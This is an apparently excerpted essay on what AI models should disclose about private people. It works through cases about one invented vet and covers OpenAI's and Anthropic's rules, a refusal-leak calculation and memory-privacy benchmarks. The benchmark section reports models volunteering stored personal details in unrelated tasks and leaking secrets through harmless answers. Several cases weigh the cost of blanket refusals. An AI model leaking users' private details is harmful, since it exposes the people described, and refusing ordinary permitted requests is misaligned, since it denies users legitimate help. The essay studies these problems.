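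Californians can also tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive information, but this right does not apply if the business has no purpose of inferring characteristics about them. The right therefore depends partly on whether the business is trying to find something out, which is also the difference between the shop and the midwife. Since 2025 the Act has stated that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. That wording plainly covers a model that can output Brock's phone number, but it is less clear whether it covers one that could only guess whether a stranger is pregnant.

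### What "ought implies can" leaves in place

A developer might still object to all such rules on principle. Many philosophers accept that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If no useful model can prevent every disclosure, nobody has a duty to build one that does.

That is correct, but it doesn't excuse the developer from preventing particular disclosures. A hotel with ten rooms and eleven guests can't give everyone a room, but it can still give Brock one, and should if she booked first. Likewise, the theorem doesn't show that there is any one secret every useful mechanism must expose, which is why the ministry could defeat a particular string by rounding its counts.

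The theorem also concerns what readers can learn from a release, whereas many of the disputed duties concern what an organisation does itself. The shop cannot stop the midwife from guessing and has no duty to try, but it can refrain from calculating a pregnancy score, keep any score it has out of its mailings, and treat pregnant customers like everyone else.

Lawmakers have long imposed duties of this last kind. An employer may notice that an applicant is pregnant, but in many countries must not reject her for it. In 2011 the Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer use a person's sex to set premiums, although women did on average have fewer serious car accidents. Insurers could still keep the statistics and let others learn them.

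"Ought implies can" does restrict duties about drawing conclusions in the first place. People cannot choose what occurs to them, so a rule against suspecting a pregnancy would be unfair to the midwife. Software has no involuntary suspicions, but it can act on signs of pregnancy without calculating anything labelled "pregnancy". A recommendation system might learn that customers who buy unscented lotion often buy nappies six months later, and send Brock a nappy coupon on that basis, and the shop could still truthfully say that it had no pregnancy score.

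A rule against pregnancy scores would not cover that system, but a rule against sending baby coupons to people who have never bought or asked for baby products would, and an inspector could check it by opening the post. Similarly, a requirement about what a language model tells a neighbour who asks about the local vet is at least possible to meet, unlike a requirement about what the model can infer. An evaluator can test what the model says by asking it the neighbour's question.

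## Deciding what a model should answer about a person

An evaluator who puts the neighbour's question to a model also needs to know which replies are acceptable. Four questions help to settle that for a single request:

1. Where would the answer come from: the training data, the context, a search or an inference?
2. What would it add to what the user already has or could easily get?
3. Whose expectations govern the information?
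4. What would a refusal cost?

The source determines what else the developer can do. If Hanne Brock's address comes from a search, the developer can block the search, but if it comes from the weights, it stays there after a refusal, and a differently worded request may bring it out. The software around a model can log every document and search result, so those sources are easy to identify. It is harder to tell a memorised record from an inference, and retraining the model to find out would take too long while a user waits. A quicker check is to ask the same question about an invented Karen Moss with the same age and symptoms. If the model gives the same answer, it is probably an inference. The check is imperfect, because names suggest age and nationality, and a detailed enough description can identify someone without a name.

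The second question depends partly on the effort needed to find the information, which Dalenius's aim does not take into account. Giving Brock's opening hours adds nothing to what is on her website, but compiling a profile from twelve obscure pages adds a lot, even if every fact in it was already public.

The third question, which comes from contextual integrity, is whether an answer would follow the norms of the setting the information came from. The fourth is whether a partial answer would be enough. A client who wants an appointment loses nothing if the assistant offers Wednesday without explaining why Tuesday is unavailable, but a partial answer wouldn't help a patient who wants to know whether a surgeon has lost her licence.

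The questions don't come with weights, so two careful people could apply them to the same request and disagree.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version requires them to refuse requests for a person's private or sensitive details, even when a website already shows those details. No user or business customer can override this rule. For details that are already public, the rule is stricter than Dalenius's aim, which would let a model repeat anything the user could have found without it. The model must refuse regardless of how much its answer would add, which is the subject of the second question.

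What counts as private still depends partly on context. In the Spec's examples, a model should give out the office number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal mobile number, and it should list estate agents in Plano, Texas, with their contact details. If a user proposing a business partnership with a company called Acme asks for the home addresses, social security numbers and credit card details of everyone who works there, the model should decline and suggest a better way to approach the company. Declining without that suggestion would break the rules, as would refusing to give the mayor's office number or the estate agents' details.

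The rule changes when the user supplies the information. In one example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should make the spreadsheet, although it should decline to look up the same people's private numbers. OpenAI reasons that if the user already has the content, "the incremental risk for harm in transforming it is minimal", and that many other tools could do the same. This standard is relative because it compares the risk if the model helps with the risk if it doesn't.

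That reasoning works well for a directory the user could retype in an afternoon. It is weaker for ten thousand pages of office chat that a user wants turned into a table of who has been ill, since nobody would do that by hand. The Spec limits the exception by barring models from adding new disallowed material, inferring missing parts or fetching content the user has only linked to. It also requires them to assume the user has the right to supply the file, an assumption that will sometimes be false.

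On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which groups its guidance under five values, including minimising harm (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice, though the new text puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The example of the mayor's mobile number, from the October 2025 version, is also an easy case.

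Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith treat privacy as one of several values to weigh, and one consideration is how much the model's help adds to what is freely available. If a page already lists Brock's address, that is therefore some reason to answer, whereas under OpenAI's 2025 rule it makes no difference. They acknowledge that strict rules make violations easier to identify and a model harder to manipulate. But following rules rigidly can produce bad results in situations nobody foresaw, and the document explicitly rejects refusing whenever in doubt.

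OpenAI's approach is easier to turn into a withholding requirement because an evaluator can ask for a hundred home addresses and count how many the model gives. To grade a model's judgment, evaluators must first agree on the right answer in each case. Both companies warn that their models do not always behave as these documents describe, so an evaluator should test the model rather than rely on the document.

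### Her home address

The man who says he has found Brock's dog asks a model for her home address, which the model has memorised from an old online directory.

A user who gives an innocent reason for wanting someone's address may be telling the truth. Most people who want an address have an ordinary reason, such as sending a parcel or a wedding invitation, and printed phone books used to list nearly everyone. A determined stalker could probably find the address another way, so a refusal mostly inconveniences honest people.

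On the other hand, the rare bad case does serious harm that is hard to undo, since Brock might have to move house. If one asker in a thousand means harm, a company that answers a million such requests a year gives a thousand addresses to people who mean harm. The address may also be out of date, and then the stalker turns up at somebody else's door. An honest finder loses almost nothing from a refusal, because the model can give him the number of Brock's practice or suggest taking the dog to any vet to have its microchip scanned.

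The model should decline. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgment to rules, but they favour rules where mistakes are severe or where people would gain by manipulating the model, so their view supports a firm rule here.

Suppose Brock's sister uploads her Christmas card list and asks for address labels. The model should include Brock's address, even though it refused to give it to the man. The sister already has it, and Brock presumably gave it to her for this sort of purpose. A requirement that a model never output a private person's home address would forbid these labels, so the requirement should specify which sources of an address it covers.

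### An illness guessed from her posts

Brock posts on a cookery forum under her own name. Over several months she has asked for recipes without bananas, tomatoes or potatoes, mentioned that she is allowed to drink only a litre a day, and complained of being worn out on Tuesday evenings. An acquaintance pastes the posts into a chatbot and asks what is wrong with her. The model could infer that she has kidney failure and is on dialysis.

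The acquaintance may have a good reason to ask, such as cooking dinner for Brock and wanting to avoid serving something dangerous. Brock herself might paste in the same posts to see what they reveal, and a refusal would leave her exposed to anyone with a less cautious model. The posts are public, and the inference requires only textbook medical knowledge.

But Brock's forum posts were about food and didn't mention her kidneys. The acquaintance already has the posts, so the model would add only the diagnosis. That diagnosis could be wrong, because people with heart failure sometimes limit their fluids too. OpenAI's 2025 exception for user-supplied text would let a model summarise the posts, but its ban on inferring missing parts seems to rule out the diagnosis.

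The best reply depends on what the user needs. For a user planning the dinner, the model can suggest dishes without the foods Brock avoids, and need not name an illness. For a user who claims to be the author, it can point out which posts might reveal a medical condition without naming it, since Brock will know which condition that is. An acquaintance pretending to be Brock would learn less from this than from a diagnosis, but would still learn which posts might reveal a condition.

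A requirement can't achieve much more than this. The acquaintance could ask which illnesses make people avoid bananas and drink very little, without mentioning Brock, and any model useful for medical questions will answer. Declining to diagnose Brock from the posts still has some value, because it makes the user do the reading. A nosy acquaintance might do that for one person, but an employer probably wouldn't for 500 job applicants. A rule against screening people in bulk would therefore prevent more harm than a rule against discussing the illness.

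### Her risk as a smoker

Brock's brother tells a model that Brock is 34 and has smoked twenty cigarettes a day since she was 16. He asks how likely she is to get lung cancer by age 75. Suppose studies of women who keep smoking at this rate put the risk at about one in ten.

This conclusion is like the one about Mr S, the smoker in Bun and colleagues' example. The brother supplied everything personal, and the model adds a figure from published research. That figure might help him persuade her to stop smoking. Refusing would protect her very little, since he already knows that she smokes and that smoking causes cancer.

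The main argument against answering is that an employer could use the same figure to decide whom to promote. That is a reason for the model to refuse to rank employees by health risk, but not to withhold the statistic from a brother. A less serious objection is that he may mistake an average for a forecast. The model can deal with that by saying that about one in ten women who smoke this much get the disease, rather than that Hanne has a 10% chance.

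Changing the name helps show whether the model is using information about a particular person. If it gives 10% for a Karen Moss with the same habits but 25% for Hanne Brock, the extra 15 points probably come from something about Brock in its training data or context, perhaps a family history of cancer. The 25% would then be partly a leak, and the model should give 10% instead.

### The owner of an anonymous account

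Brock runs an anonymous account that accuses a chain of veterinary clinics of selling unnecessary operations. A manager at the chain asks an AI agent with a search tool to find out who runs the account.

Some people have a much better reason than this manager for asking such a question. An anonymous account may be sending threats, running a scam, or secretly promoting a company's own products. A model that never helps identify anyone may protect the people doing these things.

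Still, Brock has made her expectations unusually clear by using a pseudonym. The agent would also add a great deal, because Lermen and colleagues found that it makes such searches cheap. At 90% precision, one in ten of the people it names would be the wrong person, who might lose a job or face a lawsuit over somebody else's posts.

The agent should not name Brock. It should also avoid describing her as a vet in a particular small town, the kind of mistake that Wen and Li often saw. It can still help a victim of threats save the posts, report them to the platform and go to the police. Courts in many countries can order a platform to identify a user, and can first consider whether the complaint justifies it.

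If Brock links to the account from her practice's website, she is no longer hiding that it is hers, and the agent can name her. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, models should support personal data with citations where possible, which suggests a workable test. A model could name a private person as the owner of an account only if it can cite a page where that person publicly claims it. Otherwise, the reply should be the same whether or not the search finds a likely owner, because if the agent declines only after a successful search, the manager learns that the search worked.

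### When a refusal gives the answer away

A landlord asks a model whether a prospective tenant has a criminal conviction. Suppose that the training data contains a record of a conviction for 2% of such tenants. The model refuses in 90% of cases where a record exists and in 5% of cases where none does. Out of 1,000 tenants, the results would be:

| | Record exists | No record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
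| Model refuses | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Model answers | 2 | 931 | 933 |

The model refuses to answer about 67 tenants, 18 of whom have a record. A refusal therefore raises the probability of a record from 2% to about 27%, even though the model has not disclosed a conviction. The landlord may well choose someone else after a refusal, which is unfair to the 49 tenants without a record. An answer is also informative, since it lowers the probability to about 0.2%.

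The landlord can also ask again in different words. If the model refuses again, and the second refusal is independent of the first with the same rates, the probability rises to about 87%. The two refusals are probably not independent, because whatever triggered the first may also trigger the second, so the real figure would be lower.

One remedy is to make refusals almost equally likely with and without a record. Differential privacy at ε = 0.1 requires that the chance of a refusal and the chance of an answer each differ between the two cases by a factor of no more than about 1.105. A model that refuses 90% of the time when there is a record would then have to refuse at least 89% of the time when there is none. The number of tenants without a record whom it refuses to answer about would rise from 49 to about 872.

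In practice, declining every question of this type is simpler for the model. The landlord then learns nothing from a refusal, but other people lose useful answers. A voter cannot find out from the model that the mayor was convicted of fraud, and a tenant who shares a name with a burglar cannot benefit from an answer that tells the two apart.

A developer can reduce these drawbacks by having the model refuse only a narrow category of questions and offer an alternative. The model might decline to discuss the convictions of private individuals and explain how to request an official check. It could still answer questions about mayors and other office-holders, because a refusal would then show only that the person is not an office-holder. People who are well known only for a crime are harder to deal with, because treating them as public figures would itself suggest that they have a conviction.

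The same problem arises with information in the context. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, models should avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist unless they have permission. Similarly, Brock's assistant should say only that she is unavailable, whatever the reason. If it tells clients when she is at lunch or visiting a farm but declines to explain Tuesday morning, they will notice that Tuesday is different. The drawback is that a farmer with a sick cow won't learn that Brock is already at the farm next door.

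### Keeping stored details out of unrelated tasks

An assistant with a memory can disclose something that nobody asked about. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes the new memory section of OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec, which tells models not to use or mention context "merely because it is available". In the Spec's example, a woman who has told the model that she is pregnant later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues, and the draft must not reveal the pregnancy. The Spec calls this principle "contextual integrity", as Nissenbaum does.

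Mireshghallah and colleagues built a benchmark called CIMemories to measure how well models do this. It gives a model an invented user's profile, with more than a hundred personal details, and a series of tasks. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) gives the examples of applying for a bank loan and writing to a landlord. Labels mark whether each detail is appropriate to share for each task. A loan application may need the user's salary but should leave out her medical history. The labels matter because an assistant that shared nothing would be useless for the loan application.

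When the benchmark appeared in 2025, leading models inappropriately disclosed up to 69% of details, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026). Newer models may do better, so that figure is not a good estimate for current assistants.

Small risks also accumulate. *It Takes Two* (2026) used CIMemories to test Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, and counted a detail as leaked if the model had ever disclosed it inappropriately. After 48 tasks, the model had leaked about 26% of the details. The rate for each task can be much lower. For example, a detail with an independent 0.6% chance of leaking in each of 48 tasks has a 25% chance of leaking at least once. An evaluator who tests an assistant with a single email could easily miss a risk that small.

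Additional training kept the total below 5% in the same experiment. The method taught the model to judge whether each detail suited the task. A fixed list of forbidden topics would fail when the same detail belongs in one message and not in another. But *Privacy Collapse* warns that a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may start volunteering stored details, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A developer whose model passes a privacy test should therefore repeat the test after any further fine-tuning.

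Models have the most trouble withholding details that seem relevant. *PiSAs* (2026) tested systems in which AI agents work for several users at once. With GPT-5.6-Sol and a strong privacy instruction, the system had much more trouble leaving out private details that looked useful for the task than plainly unrelated personal ones. Brock's dialysis seems relevant to a reply about when she is free, but not to a reminder about a dog's vaccinations.

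A related test, *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), limits how much detail a model may give about a person. For example, it may be allowed to disclose that someone works in healthcare but not that she is a vet. Eleven models broke the limit in 10% of cases on average. Llama-3.1-70B did best, at 6.5%, and GPT-4o-mini did worst, at 13.2%, though both models are now old. Models often broke the limit when the task called for the restricted information, such as describing someone's career without being specific about her occupation, but rarely did so when the same profiles and limits came with a task that didn't call for it.

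A user who gives conflicting instructions like these may not have noticed the conflict, and the model can ask which instruction matters more. KIberblick reports that OpenAI's new rules recommend asking, or stating the assumption, when a matter is unclear or sensitive.

These benchmarks mostly check what a reply's wording discloses. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar et al., 2026) found that a secret in a model's context can affect its harmless answers enough for someone to infer the secret, even when the model refuses to reveal it. Leaving dialysis off the calendar therefore protects Brock better than instructing the model not to mention it. An assistant that only books appointments needs to know only when Brock is busy.
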